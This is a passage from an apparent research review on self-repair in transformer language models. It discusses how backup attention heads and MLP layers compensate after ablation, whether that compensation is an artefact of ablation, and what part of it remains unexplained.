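In Pythia-410M, backup heads may not respond directly to the loss of the ablated heads' output. Gupta and colleagues removed that output from the input to selected backup heads but left it available to every other component. The backups' contribution hardly changed, although it had increased after a full ablation. Other components probably carry the information from the ablated heads to the backups, so the mechanism is more complicated than a backup head detecting that a task is unfinished.

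### One pattern of response, several possible uses

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought its variability made one unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues describe a later component's contribution by the equation

contribution = own part + γ × signal

where the signal is the earlier component's information about the answer, and γ is a fixed number. The signal is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the information is missing and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. If γ is negative, the later component contributes more to the correct answer as the signal weakens.

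The line, fitted to measurements at three signal strengths in four language models, predicted responses at two intermediate strengths to within a median of 9 per cent of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, it also fitted seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven had a negative γ. Versions of the four models without instruction tuning, a later stage of training, showed the same kinds of response, so instruction tuning did not create them.

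The equation describes erasure and iterative correction equally well. An MLP layer that subtracts 0.7 in the intact model and nothing after the ablation has a negative γ. So does the toy network's second layer, which contributes 0.25 when the first layer is present and 0.5 when it is missing. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe well the way many components respond, but they don't explain why training made γ negative. Calibration, correction of earlier mistakes and iterative inference could each have made it negative.

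### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can create a combination of internal activity that no real text would produce. Training does not prepare a model for such states, so its response may be hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were compensating for damage, but became more cautious after finding how much normalization contributed to the apparent repair. They warn that other apparent repair may also be an accidental result of unusual activity.

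Zero ablation can greatly shrink the residual stream and exaggerate the effect of normalization, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or holding the normalization divisor fixed. Ahmad and colleagues show that zero and mean ablation also remove different amounts of the relevant signal on different prompts, and sometimes push it far outside its normal range. This could account for some of the variation in self-repair from one token to the next.

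But the objection does not rule out self-repair altogether. Ahmad and colleagues found steady compensation when they replaced a component's value on one prompt with its value on a closely matched prompt. Each value was natural, although its combination with the rest of the network's activity might not have been. Normalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. They caution that this limit does not apply to deletion, because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shrink the stream.

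Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights in ten heads of Pythia-410M. Those heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. The damage was deliberately crude, so it does not represent normal compression.

The backups' response also depends on which heads are removed. In the control by Gong and colleagues described earlier, removing other trios of heads failed to reveal the known backups, even though those trios matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model's output. Holding normalization fixed made the signal from the backups clearer. Their response is therefore specific to the lost function, not just a general reaction to unusual activity.

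Ablation is an unnatural test, but it can also reveal a mechanism that operates in the intact network. Copy suppression acts on ordinary text whether or not anyone ablates a head. Ablating a head changes the input to copy suppression, which produces self-repair as a side effect.

### The part that remains unexplained

About half of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL came from a net increase in support from other heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from normalization and reduced copy suppression. With twenty or more heads ablated, the increase in support was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression. McDougall and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 small implies that other heads contributed 61 per cent of the repair, although their total excluded MLP layers and normalization.

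A small net response can also hide larger changes. In Pythia-12B, attention heads outside the damaged and suppressing groups increased their combined contribution by only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 responding heads from changing, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. Some heads may reduce the loss while others increase it, or the responding heads may affect the answer through later components. The experiment did not distinguish between these possibilities.

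Iterative inference is the best available explanation for this remaining support, but its use in the intact model still needs a direct test. Researchers could leave every head in place and block only the influence that suppresses the backup heads. If predictions on ordinary text got worse, the suppression would be useful even when no head is missing. If predictions stayed the same, usefulness in the intact model would not explain why the connection exists.
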